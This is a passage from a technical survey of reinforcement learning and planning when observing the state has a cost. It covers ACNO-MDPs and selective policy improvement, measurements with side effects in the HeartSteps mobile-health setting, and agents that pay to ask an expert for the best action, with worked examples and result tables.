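Kapoor and Nair (2025), in *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost*, let the agent choose its actions freely. They use the ACNO-MDP with known probabilities and a known starting state. Between looks, the agent's belief depends only on the last state it saw, $s$, and the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ it has taken since. If $T(a)$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, the belief is row $s$ of the product $T(a_1)T(a_2)\cdots T(a_n)$.

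Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein had used the same description in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* in 1996. They arranged the beliefs in trees, one for each state, with a branch for each action. Acting without looking moves the agent one level down its current tree, and looking moves it to the root of the tree for the state it sees.

Every look returns the agent to one of the same $S$ roots. With $A$ actions and at most $N$ blind actions in a row, the agent can therefore have at most $S(1+A+\dots+A^N)$ different beliefs, however long it runs. The planner of Avalos and colleagues exploits these returns by keeping one node for each exactly known state and reusing it after every request. Kapoor and Nair stress that these beliefs are countable, whereas the beliefs of a general POMDP form a continuum. This is a smaller advantage, because a general POMDP with finitely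 many actions and observations also reaches only countably many beliefs from a given start.

### When the agent should always look

If looks are cheap enough, there is nothing to plan. Let $V$ and $Q$ be the values in the ordinary MDP, where looks are free. Kapoor and Nair state their results in costs, but in terms of rewards they prove that the agent should look at every step if

$$c<\gamma\min_{s,a,a'}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[V(s')-Q(s',a')\big].$$

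As in the measuring value of act-then-measure, the sum is the reward the agent expects to lose by choosing one action $a'$ for all the states it might be in. The minimum gives the smallest such loss. The proof starts with a policy that always looks and replaces one look with a blind action. This saves $c$ but loses at least the right-hand side. If no such replacement helps from any belief, the policy is optimal by the standard policy improvement theorem for MDPs.

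Kapoor and Nair illustrate this with two states, 0 and 1, two actions, Red and Blue, and a discount factor of 0.5. Red carries no penalty in state 0 and Blue carries none in state 1, while the wrong action carries a penalty of 1.

| Action | Penalty | Chance of state 0 next | Chance of state 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red in state 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Blue in state 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Red in state 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
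| Blue in state 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that always sees the state never takes the wrong action. An agent that has not looked has an expected loss equal to the probability that its next action is wrong. That probability is at least 0.1, the smallest in the table, so the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With a penalty of 0.01 per look, the agent should always look. The threshold is exact here, because when the penalty is above 0.05, an agent in state 1 does better to take Blue without looking and follow it with Red.

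In many other models the condition is useless because the minimum runs over every state and action, including ones that a sensible agent would never use. A single action whose outcome is certain makes the minimum zero, as does an end state in which no action matters.

### Cutting off the blind steps

For more expensive looks, Kapoor and Nair solve a simpler problem in which the agent must look again after $N$ blind actions in a row. This is a finite MDP, which standard methods solve exactly. From any known state, the restriction reduces the return by at most

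$$\frac{\gamma^N c}{1-\gamma}.$$

This holds because the agent can copy the best unrestricted plan for $N$ blind steps and then look at every step. Always looking loses at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, and under this plan that loss begins $N$ steps later.

In the two-state example with a penalty of 0.25 for looking, the error bound is $0.5^N\times0.5$. This is 0.0156 for $N=5$ and 0.0078 for $N=6$, so a limit of six blind steps guarantees an error under 0.01. The finite problem then has 254 beliefs.

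The true error is already zero at $N=2$. From state 0, the best plan is Red without a look, then Red with a look. From state 1, the best plan is Blue and then Red, both without a look, followed by Red with a look. The agent can go longer without looking after seeing state 1 because Blue takes it to state 0 nine times out of ten. Penalties and looks add up to 0.350 from state 0 and 0.237 from state 1, compared with 0.5 from either state for an agent that always looks.

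A sharper test can certify that a cut-off plan is optimal. For every sequence of $N+1$ blind actions, the planner adds up the expected penalties, assuming that all later looks are free. If the lowest total is at least as high as the cut-off plan's own total, the agent can ignore longer blind runs. From state 1, the lowest total is 0.2258 for $N=3$ and 0.2376 for $N=4$. The plan's total is 0.2370, so the test fails at $N=3$ and succeeds at $N=4$. At $N=4$, it also succeeds from state 0.

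Hansen and colleagues had found a similar test for learning agents. Their Q-learning algorithm stops extending a blind sequence once the reward collected so far, plus the value of a free look at that point, is no more than the value of the state where the sequence began. They proved that the algorithm still converges to an optimal policy. In their example, a robot crosses a 20-cell grid with unreliable moves. Sequences of up to five actions give more than 64,000 combinations of last seen state and blind actions. With the rule, the robot had to explore fewer than 1,000, even with no limit on sequence length.

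Checking that the plan has stopped changing as $N$ grows is not enough, because it can still change at a larger $N$. Kapoor and Nair give a second two-state example, with a price of 0.005, in which always looking is the best plan for every $N$ from 0 to 3. At $N=4$, the best plan from one of the states has four blind actions. Skipping one look there does not improve the plan, but skipping four does, by only about 0.00006.

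The cut-off is impractical for large problems. A task with 716 states and 25 actions has more than 11 million beliefs at $N=3$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a price of 0.1, the general bound falls below 0.01 only at $N=688$.

### Selective policy improvement

Kapoor and Nair's algorithm, selective policy improvement (SPI), follows only one promising blind sequence from each state. It starts from a reference policy, which is normally to always look.

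1. Take one state as just seen.
2. Calculate the return from the best action with a look, followed by the reference policy. Then calculate the return from the best blind action, followed by the best action with a look and the reference policy.
3. If the blind option is better, add its action to the sequence, update the belief and return to step 2. Otherwise, or when the sequence reaches a set maximum length, stop extending it and end with a look.
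4. Adopt the sequence for this state if it does better than the reference policy.
5. After treating every state in this way, recalculate the values and repeat with the new policy as the reference. Stop when a pass improves no state's value by more than a chosen small amount.

In the first two-state example, at a price of 0.25, the first pass delays looking too long. The reference values are computed as if the agent will pay for every later look, so at each step, delaying the look by one more step seems better. Under the resulting policy, the agent almost never looks, and the cost is about 0.38 from state 0 and 0.25 from state 1. The second pass uses these lower costs and finds the optimal plan.

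Act-then-measure omits this second pass. Kapoor and Nair show that it amounts to a single improvement step on the policy of always looking, with the QMDP rule fixing the control action in advance. In the example, it never looks and stays at about 0.38 and 0.25. It would also miss another kind of plan, described by Avalos and colleagues, in which one action is best when looking is penalized, even though a different action is best both when looking has no penalty and when there is no looking.

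SPI never makes the policy worse from any state the agent has just seen, but it can miss the optimum because it stops extending a blind sequence at the first step that brings no benefit. In the example where only a run of four blind actions helps, the agent would therefore keep looking at every step.

Several researchers had worked on the same trade-off earlier. Bayer (1999), in *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes*, observed that approximate planners dealt with how to act when lost but not how to avoid getting lost. She proposed including a penalty for observations in the rewards of the underlying MDP and solving it again, so that the penalty for "getting unlost" spreads back to the actions that make it necessary. Her short paper describes the method but gives no results.

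In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) studied agents that receive no observations but can consult an oracle, such as a person or a very accurate sensor, which reveals the exact state for a fixed penalty. At each step the agent either acts or consults the oracle, so consulting also takes time. Their first algorithm, JIV, used the values of the underlying MDP, much as act-then-measure does. In *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2008) report that JIV rarely finds the optimal solution. They added lookahead and proved that the new version can get as close to the optimum as desired. For a fixed accuracy, its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and observations.

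Kapoor and Nair believe their results are the first in this setting to give suboptimality guarantees and explicit price thresholds. The claim about guarantees is too broad, given this proof, the loss bound for act-then-measure, and the near-optimality proof of Avalos and colleagues. Kapoor and Nair's more specific contribution is a threshold and an error bound that a planner can calculate for a particular model.

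### How well SPI performs

Kapoor and Nair compared SPI with act-then-measure and with SARSOP, a general POMDP solver that concentrates on the beliefs an agent is likely to reach under a good plan. Their largest test is ICU-Sepsis, a simulation based on hospital records, with 716 patient states, 25 combinations of drugs and doses, and a reward of 1 for survival. Taxi has 500 states, and its agent picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid where moves sometimes go sideways. The agent receives 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for most other steps.

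The table gives average returns after subtracting the penalty for looking, with computing times in brackets. SARSOP had 3,000 seconds on ICU-Sepsis and 100 seconds on Taxi.

| Task and price of a look | Act-then-measure | SARSOP | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-Sepsis, 0.005 | 0.740 (285 s) | 0.741 | 0.765 (23 s) |
| ICU-Sepsis, 0.01 | 0.715 (782 s) | 0.741 | 0.747 (1,252 s) |
| ICU-Sepsis, 0.05 | 0.714 (833 s) | 0.741 | 0.742 (2,205 s) |
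| ICU-Sepsis, 0.1 | 0.714 (916 s) | 0.740 | 0.745 (2,757 s) |
| Taxi, 0.1 | 0.908 (2.0 s) | −22 | 0.911 (25.2 s) |
| Taxi, 0.5 | −0.359 (1.7 s) | −1.2 | −0.306 (19.7 s) |
| Taxi, 1 | −2.761 (1.8 s) | −2.705 | −1.598 (17.8 s) |
| Taxi, 5 | −19.664 (38.4 s) | −20 | −9.778 (117.8 s) |

SPI has the highest return in every row, but its lead over SARSOP on ICU-Sepsis is clear only at the lowest penalty per look. At a penalty of 0.05, the lead is 0.001, and SPI's plan was not optimal, because it earned 0.742 when the plan SPI found for a penalty of 0.1 would have earned at least 0.745. SPI was also slower than act-then-measure in every row but the first, taking about three times as long on ICU-Sepsis at the highest penalty.

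On Taxi, SPI's advantage grows with the penalty for looking. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that never delivers a passenger and loses 1 at every step has a return of −20. The other two methods did hardly better than that at a penalty of 5. SARSOP's −22 at the lowest penalty is a failure of the solver, because its plan for a penalty of 0.5 would have earned at least −1.2 there.

The results are more mixed on the frozen lake with fully slippery ice. The next table gives returns on the standard 4 × 4 map, in thousandths of the reward for reaching the goal. It includes the fast informed bound and the exact solution with at most three blind steps in a row.

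| Method | Price 0.001 | Price 0.005 | Price 0.01 | Price 0.05 | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-then-measure | 62.42 | 36.52 | 6.72 | 16.57 | 0.04 s |
| At most 3 blind steps | 62.42 | 36.53 | 20.47 | −28.75 | 11.5 s |
| SARSOP | 62.42 | 36.53 | 20.79 | 23.08 | 1.7 s |
| Fast informed bound | 62.42 | 31.43 | 23.08 | 23.08 | 8.3 s |
| SPI | 62.42 | 36.53 | 20.99 | 23.08 | 0.4 s |

The fast informed bound earned 23.08 at both of the higher prices, so its plan never includes looking. SPI found an equally good plan at 0.05 but missed it at 0.01, so Kapoor and Nair's statement that SPI consistently outperforms the fast informed bound is not quite right. The limit of three blind steps is harmful at 0.05 because it forces the agent to look. SARSOP also slightly outperformed SPI on the 8 × 8 map at the three higher prices, earning 3.36 against 3.33. On a 4 × 4 map designed to be hard,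 act-then-measure earned nothing at those prices, while SPI earned between 1.35 and 3.69.

SARSOP achieved these results on the lake only after Kapoor and Nair multiplied all rewards and prices by 1,000 during planning. Without the rescaling, SARSOP did worse than act-then-measure and the fast informed bound. This rescaling does not change which plan is best, so the poor results came from how the solver's default settings handled very small rewards. The same rescaling did not help on Taxi.

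### When the model is known only within bounds

All of these planners rely on exact transition probabilities. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* gives the agent only a lower and an upper bound for each one. The agent plans for the worst case, as if an opponent chose the probabilities within these bounds at every step to minimize the agent's return.

The worst case depends on whether the agent looks. In one example, the agent moves to one of two states. The right action earns 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, and the wrong action earns nothing. If the agent looks, the opponent always sends it to the poorer state, and it earns 0.8. If the agent doesn't look, a predictable outcome would help it, so the opponent sends it to the poorer state with probability 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Both actions then have an expected reward of 0.44, so looking gains the agent about 0.36. A planner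 that assumed the same worst case either way would treat the poorer state as certain and find no benefit in looking.

Greater uncertainty about the model can also make the agent look less. Suppose a risky action earns 1 in a lucky state and −1 in an unlucky one, a safe action earns 0 in both, and looking reduces the reward by 0.2. The opponent always gives the unlucky state its highest allowed probability, $p$. Looking first and taking the risk only in the lucky state earns $(1-p)-0.2$ on average, and this is the best strategy when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If $p$ is 0.95, the agent plays safe without looking, even if the true probability is 0.5 and looking would have earned 0.3.

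The paper proposes "measurement leniency", in which the agent keeps the control actions of its cautious plan but adds measurements that would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, such as one with average probabilities. Even in the worst case, the added measurements reduce the return by no more than their combined penalties, which total at most $c/(1-\gamma)$.

In a maze test, the agents planned for one level of uncertainty and then acted in environments with more or less of it. Lenient agents, which added looks based on an average or optimistic model, did slightly worse than cautious ones in the harshest environments and better in the milder ones. In a drone simulation with 39,204 states, leniency made no significant difference. Both the cautious and the lenient planners reached the goal more often than act-then-measure with a fixed worst-case model, but they also looked more often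 and scored slightly lower once the penalty for looking was subtracted. The comparison favoured act-then-measure because the exact worst case was too hard to compute, so the simulation used the fixed worst-case model that act-then-measure had planned for.

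## Measurements that affect the thing measured

An ACNO-MDP assumes that measuring lowers the reward but doesn't change the state. The second assumption fits phone surveys poorly, because a person who receives too many may stop opening the app. Gao and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) drop it in their actively observable MDP (AOMDP).

Their application is HeartSteps, a program that sends people suggestions to go for a walk. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) also uses HeartSteps as a case study and warns that intervening too often can burden participants until they disengage.

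### Two decisions in each step

The state in an AOMDP has a part $Z_t$ that the agent always sees and a hidden part $U_t$. The agent also receives a free but noisy reading of the hidden part, the emission $O_t$. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent sees $Z_t$ and $O_t$.
2. It decides whether to measure. If it does ($I_t=1$), it sees $U_t$ exactly.
3. It chooses a control action $A_t$.
4. The world moves to a new state $(Z_{t+1},U_{t+1})$, with probabilities that depend on the old state, on $A_t$ and on $I_t$. The reward is a known function of the new state, so it may be hidden too.

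A measurement has no price here. It can only do harm through the presence of $I_t$ in the last step.

In HeartSteps, each time step is one day. The hidden state is the user's commitment to being active, which is also the reward. A survey reveals its value for the previous day. The emission can be the number of times the user exercised without a prompt. The visible state includes engagement, which *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) computes from how many app pages the user viewed over the past week. Surveys and walking suggestions both reduce engagement, and low engagement makes later suggestions less effective.

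The two decisions in a step differ in what the agent knows and what it can do. The state at the second decision also includes whether the agent has just measured, because that affects what happens next. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a periodic POMDP, whose rules alternate between the two half-steps. Each half-step has a discount factor of $\sqrt\gamma$, so a whole step has a discount factor of $\gamma$. The best policy consists of two functions of the belief, one for measuring and one for control.

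### The value of measuring, with its side effect

Suppose the agent knows the model. Let $V_1(u)$ be the best value from the control decision onwards if the agent has measured and found the hidden state $u$. Let $V_0(b)$ be the best value if it has not measured and has belief $b$, and $V_0(u)$ the value if it knew $u$ without having measured. Gao and colleagues show that the advantage of measuring is, up to a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$,

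$$\underbrace{\sum_u b(u)\big[V_1(u)-V_0(u)\big]}_{\text{delayed effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_u b(u)V_0(u)-V_0(b)}_{\text{immediate effect}}.$$

The immediate effect is the ordinary value of information, which is never negative. The delayed effect is the difference in value between an agent that disturbed the world to get its knowledge and one that has the same knowledge without having disturbed it. This effect can be negative enough to make measuring a mistake.

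If measuring has no side effect, the first term is zero. Gao and colleagues prove that measuring then cannot lower the policy's value, although they write that it strictly improves the value. The gain can still be zero, as with the 70% test.

### When a fixed price is good enough

An ACNO-MDP represents the delayed effect of a measurement as a constant, $-c$. This is accurate if every measurement does the same total damage, regardless of the state and what the agent does later.

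A simple linear model has this property. Suppose a survey lowers engagement by $\delta$, and a fraction $\rho$ of any drop in engagement carries over to the next day. Each unit of engagement adds $w$ to commitment, and a fraction $\kappa$ of any change in commitment carries over as well. The total discounted damage from one survey is then

$$\frac{w\,\delta}{(1-\gamma\rho)(1-\gamma\kappa)},$$

which does not depend on the state. Gao and colleagues use $\gamma=0.9$ and estimate $\kappa$ at 0.861 from HeartSteps data. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the total is almost 16 times the first day's loss, so a price based only on the first day would be far too low. With the right price, though, the ACNO-MDP would give the right decisions.

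A fixed penalty for each measurement doesn't work when the harm from measuring depends on the circumstances. Suppose an app sends a user one of two messages each day for 100 days. The user is in one of two moods each day, with equal probability regardless of the past, and the mood determines which message works. The right message earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A survey reveals the mood, but the user deletes the app after receiving surveys on two days in a row.

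| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Survey every day | 2 |
| Never survey | 50 |
| Survey every other day | 75 |

An agent that subtracts a fixed penalty for each survey treats every day the same, because a survey always raises that day's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. It surveys every day if the penalty is below 0.5 and never if the penalty is above 0.5. Except for a tie at exactly 0.5, no fixed penalty leads it to survey every other day. The correct penalty is the future reward that a survey gives up. This is at most 0.5 after a day without a survey, but it is the value of all the remaining days after a day with one.

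The HeartSteps simulator has this kind of dependence too. The damage from a survey depends on the user's current engagement, which also affects how well a suggestion works.

### Learning from hidden states

Side effects also make the model harder to learn. The transitions after measured and unmeasured steps may differ, unlike in an ACNO-MDP, and the agent never sees the hidden state from which an unmeasured step starts. It has to infer that state and the model together.

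Gao and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents the belief by a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each of their 50 particles is a possible history of the hidden state. On each day, the algorithm updates every particle:

1. It draws model parameters from their probability distribution given the particle's history.
2. It uses these parameters to draw a value for today's hidden state.
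3. It gives the particle more weight if its history and today's value make the new visible state and emission likely.
4. If a few particles have most of the weight, it replaces the set with copies drawn in proportion to weight.
5. If the agent measures, it sets today's value to the true one in every particle and reweights the particles by how well they predicted it.

The third step extracts information about the past. If yesterday's hidden state affects today's step count, a surprising count is evidence against the particles with the wrong state for yesterday. Drawing new parameters every day keeps repeated copying from leaving only a few of the values drawn at the start. These draws are fast because Gao and colleagues assume linear relationships with Gaussian noise, so the distribution has an exact formula.

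The agent chooses actions with randomized least-squares value iteration, which estimates action values as a weighted sum of features, such as engagement and the average commitment across the particles. Each day, the agent draws one set of weights at random from their estimated distribution and takes the action with the highest estimated value under those weights. Actions with uncertain values sometimes have the highest estimate, so the agent tries them.

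Errors in the estimated values can make measuring look better than it is. The immediate effect is the average of several maxima minus a single maximum, and random errors tend to inflate the average more than the single maximum. Gao and colleagues counter this with double Q-learning, which uses separate estimates to choose an action and to evaluate it.

In the HeartSteps experiments, the chosen features let the estimated advantage of a survey vary with engagement and average commitment, but not with the spread of the particles, which reflects the agent's uncertainty. The agent therefore cannot learn to send a survey when it is most uncertain, even though a survey's immediate effect depends on that uncertainty.

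### What is proved about learning speed

Hidden states can make learning extremely slow. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock with a good and a bad hidden state. One correct action at each step keeps the lock in the good state, and any other action puts it in the bad state permanently. The agent learns which state the lock is in only at the end. With 10 possible actions at each of 9 steps, there are a billion combinations to try.

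Measurements remove this difficulty even if looking jams the lock for the rest of the episode. In each episode, the agent can repeat the moves it already knows, try one new action and then look. It needs at most 9 tests per move, or 81 episodes in all, and can then open the lock without looking.

Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the observations over $m$ steps can distinguish any two different mixtures of hidden states. A number $\alpha>0$ measures how clearly the observations distinguish them. In such a POMDP with $A$ actions, an agent can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of episodes that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and is polynomial in the numbers of states and observations, the episode length, $A^m$ and $1/\alpha$.

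In a 2025 preprint, Gao and colleagues state that every AOMDP meets this condition with $m=2$ and $\alpha=1$ if it has finitely many states, episodes of fixed length and a reward that depends only on the visible state. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it merges the two decisions of a step into one, so the agent commits to its control action before it sees the measurement result. The value $\alpha=1$ is also too high when the emission is noisy. Liu and colleagues guarantee only $1/\sqrt{O}$, where $O$ is the number of possible observations, even when every observation identifies the state.

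The result does not cover HeartSteps, where the states are continuous, the reward is hidden and a user whom surveys have driven away does not start afresh. It also does not apply to Gao and colleagues' own algorithm. The result relies instead on a method from Liu and colleagues that searches over all plausible models, which takes too much computation to use in practice.

### The HeartSteps simulations

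Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 42 simulated users, each based on one participant in a HeartSteps trial. They compared it with agents that always or never send the survey but otherwise learn in the same way, and with Dyna-ATMQ, the act-then-measure algorithm. They repeated each experiment 50 times and measured reward relative to an agent that sends neither surveys nor suggestions.

The study varied two effects, both in units of the random day-to-day variation in commitment. The first was how much a suggestion's effect changes with commitment, which averaged 0.026, 0.119 or 0.191. The benefit of knowing commitment depends on the size of this change. The second was the harm from a survey, which was 0, 0.010 or 0.039. The table shows which agent earned the most.

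| Change in a suggestion's effect | No harm | Harm 0.010 | Harm 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always survey | Never survey | Never survey |
| 0.119 | Always survey | Gao and colleagues' algorithm | Never survey |
| 0.191 | Always survey | Gao and colleagues' algorithm | Never survey |

The algorithm came close to the best agent when surveys did no harm. At the highest level of harm, it fell behind early on while it learned about the damage, but later gained reward faster than the agent that never surveyed. The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two levels of harm, and the table follows the arrangement of the paper's plots.

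The algorithm beat the fixed rules only where Gao and colleagues had strengthened the link between commitment and the effect of a suggestion. When the link was set to 0.026, the value that comes directly from the trial data, some fixed rule always did better. However, a real program's designer would not know in advance which fixed rule to choose, and the algorithm adapted by sending fewer surveys when they did more harm and more when commitment mattered more. Its estimate of how commitment changes was also almost as accurate as that of the agent that surveyed every day.

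Dyna-ATMQ generally earned less reward, even though Gao and colleagues tried measurement penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and reported its best result. But it also had to reduce the continuous state to 64 categories, so the comparison does not show how much of the shortfall came from using a fixed penalty.

The size of the harm is assumed, because the trial did not include surveys as a decision. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* reviews several experiments that varied the number of questionnaires (for example, 3, 6 or 12 a day for two weeks) and found no difference in how many people answered. But those experiments were short, and answering questionnaires differs from staying engaged with an app for months.

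A survey may also go unanswered, whereas an AOMDP measurement always reveals the truth. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a missing answer can be a sign of disengagement. The simulator in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) includes missing answers.

### Bayesian act-then-measure

Rawashdeh kept the fixed price and tried to make act-then-measure learn more reliably from little data. In place of Q-learning's fixed step towards the target, Rawashdeh's version stores a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each action value and, as in a Kalman filter, moves the mean by the fraction

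$$K=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the assumed noise in the target. It then multiplies the variance by $1-K$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.5$, the first three fractions are 0.67, 0.40 and 0.29, so the agent learns quickly at first and then settles down.

Rawashdeh compared the two versions on the 4 × 4 frozen lake with a measurement penalty of 0.05 and five runs each. The last column shows the return with the measurement penalties added back, which equals the share of episodes that reached the goal.

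| Ice and method | Return | Measurements | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-slippery, original | 0.53 | 5.65 | 81% |
| Semi-slippery, Bayesian | 0.64 | 6.42 | 96% |
| Slippery, original | −0.17 | 4.14 | 4% |
| Slippery, Bayesian | −3.64 | 83.87 | 55% |

On semi-slippery ice, the Bayesian version earned more and varied less between runs. Rawashdeh also lists results for the small test in which an agent can go back from a bad state, but they are identical to the semi-slippery figures, probably because of a copying error.

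On slippery ice, the Bayesian agent reached the goal far more often, but its penalties for measuring totaled about 4.2 per episode, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1. Rawashdeh attributes this to the variance staying high in a noisy environment, which makes measuring look valuable. But the update rule shrinks the variance at every update, however noisy the data are, and the decision to measure uses only the means. The agent may measure so much because $K$ falls too quickly for it to correct early mistakes in its values promptly.

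Both versions did worse on larger lakes, and the Bayesian one declined faster. They also did poorly in ADAPTS, a simulator that is based on the same HeartSteps trial and models surveys as reducing engagement. Over 500 simulated days, both earned slightly positive rewards with no lasting improvement, and the difference was within the noise. The original version gradually reduced its surveys to just under 40% of opportunities, while the Bayesian version stayed above 80%. Neither could learn that its surveys were lowering engagement, because act-then-measure estimates the same transitions whether or not the agent measures.

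## Asking an expert for the best action

An agent can also ask an expert what it should do now. This is called a policy query, and each one carries a fixed penalty. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed these queries for robots and dialogue systems that work with people. A user may know that the robot should go to the coffee machine but find it hard to put a number on how good that would be, or to describe the situation in terms of the planner's internal states. The work first appeared in 2008, and an expanded version followed in 2012.

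The agent acts in a POMDP without knowing the model, which consists of the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. It treats the model as part of the hidden state and never sees a reward. The expert knows the true model and everything the agent has done and observed.

### When the agent asks

The agent keeps a set of candidate models. Each model $i$ has a weight $w_i$, its own belief $b_i$ about the state, and its own action values $Q_i$. The Bayes risk of an action is the reward the agent expects to lose by taking it instead of the action that is best under the true model:

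$$BR(a)=\sum_i w_i\Big[\max_{a'}Q_i(b_i,a')-Q_i(b_i,a)\Big].$$

(Doshi-Velez and colleagues write the risk with the opposite sign.) The agent finds the action with the smallest risk and takes it if that risk is at most the penalty for a query, $\xi$. Otherwise it asks the expert and follows the recommendation. The measuring value in act-then-measure has the same form, with states in place of models.

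Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut or go the long way round. It gives weight 0.7 to a model in which taking the shortcut is harmless and 0.3 to one in which taking it ruins a new floor.

| Action | Value if harmless | Value if it ruins the floor | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −10 | 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 |
| Long way | 8 | 8 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |

The long way has the smaller risk, 1.4. The robot asks if the penalty for a query is 1, but goes the long way without asking if the penalty is 2.

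The rule counts only the answer's value for the present decision. At a price of 2, the robot would never ask and would go the long way on every trip. Because it sees no rewards, it could not learn from experience whether the shortcut is harmless. Over 100 trips it would lose 140 on average, although a single reliable answer for 2 would have shown it which route was better.

### What an answer reveals

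The tiger problem, a standard test, shows how advice can reveal a reward. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen or open a door. Suppose opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. The task ends when the agent opens a door, and rewards are not discounted. The agent doesn't know the penalty for opening the tiger's door.

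After hearing the tiger once, the agent should open the other door if the penalty is below about 4 and listen again if it is higher. An expert who says "listen" therefore reveals that the penalty is above about 4. If the agent then hears the tiger on the same side again, it should open the other door if the penalty is below about 53. If the expert now says "open", the agent knows that the penalty is between about 4 and 53, without having opened the tiger's door or been told the penalty. Observing the state directly would have shown where the tiger was, but not the size of the penalty.

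The advice doesn't reveal where the tiger is, because the expert recommends the best action given only what the agent has heard. An agent that knew the model could work out the same answer itself, so it would gain nothing by asking. If the expert could see behind the doors, "Open the left door" would reveal the tiger's position, but the agent could no longer read the answer as a judgement about the penalty.

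An expert's answer can also have several explanations. If the agent knows neither the penalty nor how good its hearing is, the answer "listen" may mean that the penalty is high or that the agent's hearing is poor, so the agent can no longer update its estimates of the two separately.

### Updating the candidate models

Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that a correct model disagrees with the expert's answer 30% of the time. After each answer, the agent multiplies the weight of each model that recommends the same action by 0.7 and of each model that recommends a different one by 0.3, then rescales the weights. If the expert never erred, the agent could instead eliminate every model that disagrees, but the researchers found this too strict. A few answers could leave only a tiny region of possible models, and the agent's whole sample could fall outside it. The expert may also make mistakes,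 and so may the approximate planner that works out what each model recommends.

This makes the agent slower to act on the expert's answers. If asking carries a penalty of 1 and the expert answers "shortcut", the weight of the harmless model rises from 0.7 to 0.84. The smallest risk is now 1.69, so the robot asks again the next time. The risk of the shortcut falls below 1, to 0.59, only after three such answers. With the strict rule, one answer would be enough.

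Reweighting can't help if all the candidates are poor, so the agent draws new ones after every 100 interactions, or sooner if all the weights become very low:

1. It draws a sequence of states that could have produced its actions and observations.
2. It counts the transitions and observations in that sequence and draws new probabilities that fit the counts. It repeats these two steps several times.
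3. It draws rewards, either from its original assumptions or from near the average of its previous models.
4. It solves the new model, replays the history up to each past query, and weights the model by how often it agrees with the expert.

The first two steps ignore the expert's answers because it is easy to sample models that fit the history but hard to sample ones that also fit the advice. The weights in the last step then account for the answers.

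### How much the agent can lose

Sampling and approximate planning can make the agent misjudge a risk. Let $\delta$ be the probability that this happens at a given step and that the agent's loss exceeds $\xi$. In the worst case, the mistake traps the agent in a state where it receives the lowest reward, $R_{\min}$, for ever. Under these assumptions, the agent's expected return is at least

$$\eta\Big(V^*-\frac{\xi}{1-\gamma}\Big)+(1-\eta)\frac{R_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \eta=\frac{(1-\delta)(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

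where $V^*$ is the best possible return. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a failure probability of 0.01, $\eta$ is 0.0495/0.0595, or about 0.83. The near-optimal return thus has a weight of 0.83 and permanent disaster a weight of 0.17, even though each step is 99% safe. If $V^*$ is 15, a query costs 0.1 and the lowest reward is 0, the bound guarantees 0.83 × (15 − 2), or about 10.8.

An agent that asked a perfect expert at every step would earn $V^*-\xi/(1-\gamma)$, which is 13 in this example and more than the bound guarantees. The bound is also an average over the models the agent initially considers possible, so it guarantees little if the agent thought the true model very unlikely.

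The theory requires a large sample of models to keep the failure probability this low. In the 2012 experiments, 50 models gave good results where the formula required more than 3,000, even with a perfect planner. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible spread of values. It also assumes that samples are independent, but each new model here depends on the one before it.

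Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argue in the 2008 version that the agent eventually stops asking. Changing every reward by less than $(1-\gamma)\xi$ changes the value of a policy by less than $\xi$, so the agent can ignore finer differences. Once it has learned the transition and observation probabilities, it has to distinguish at most

$$\Big(\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}\Big)^d$$

models, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. The agent asks only when its models disagree about what to do, so each answer rules out at least one of them. With rewards between −100 and 10, a price of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, this allows 2,200 queries for one unknown reward and 4.8 million for two. The argument also needs the strict rule, since under the softened one an answer makes a model less likely but never rules it out.

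### Results on standard problems

The 2008 experiments compared three agents, none of which saw any rewards. The table shows how much less reward each earned, on average, than the best policy.

| Problem | States | Learning with queries | Learning without queries | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
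| Hallway | 57 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

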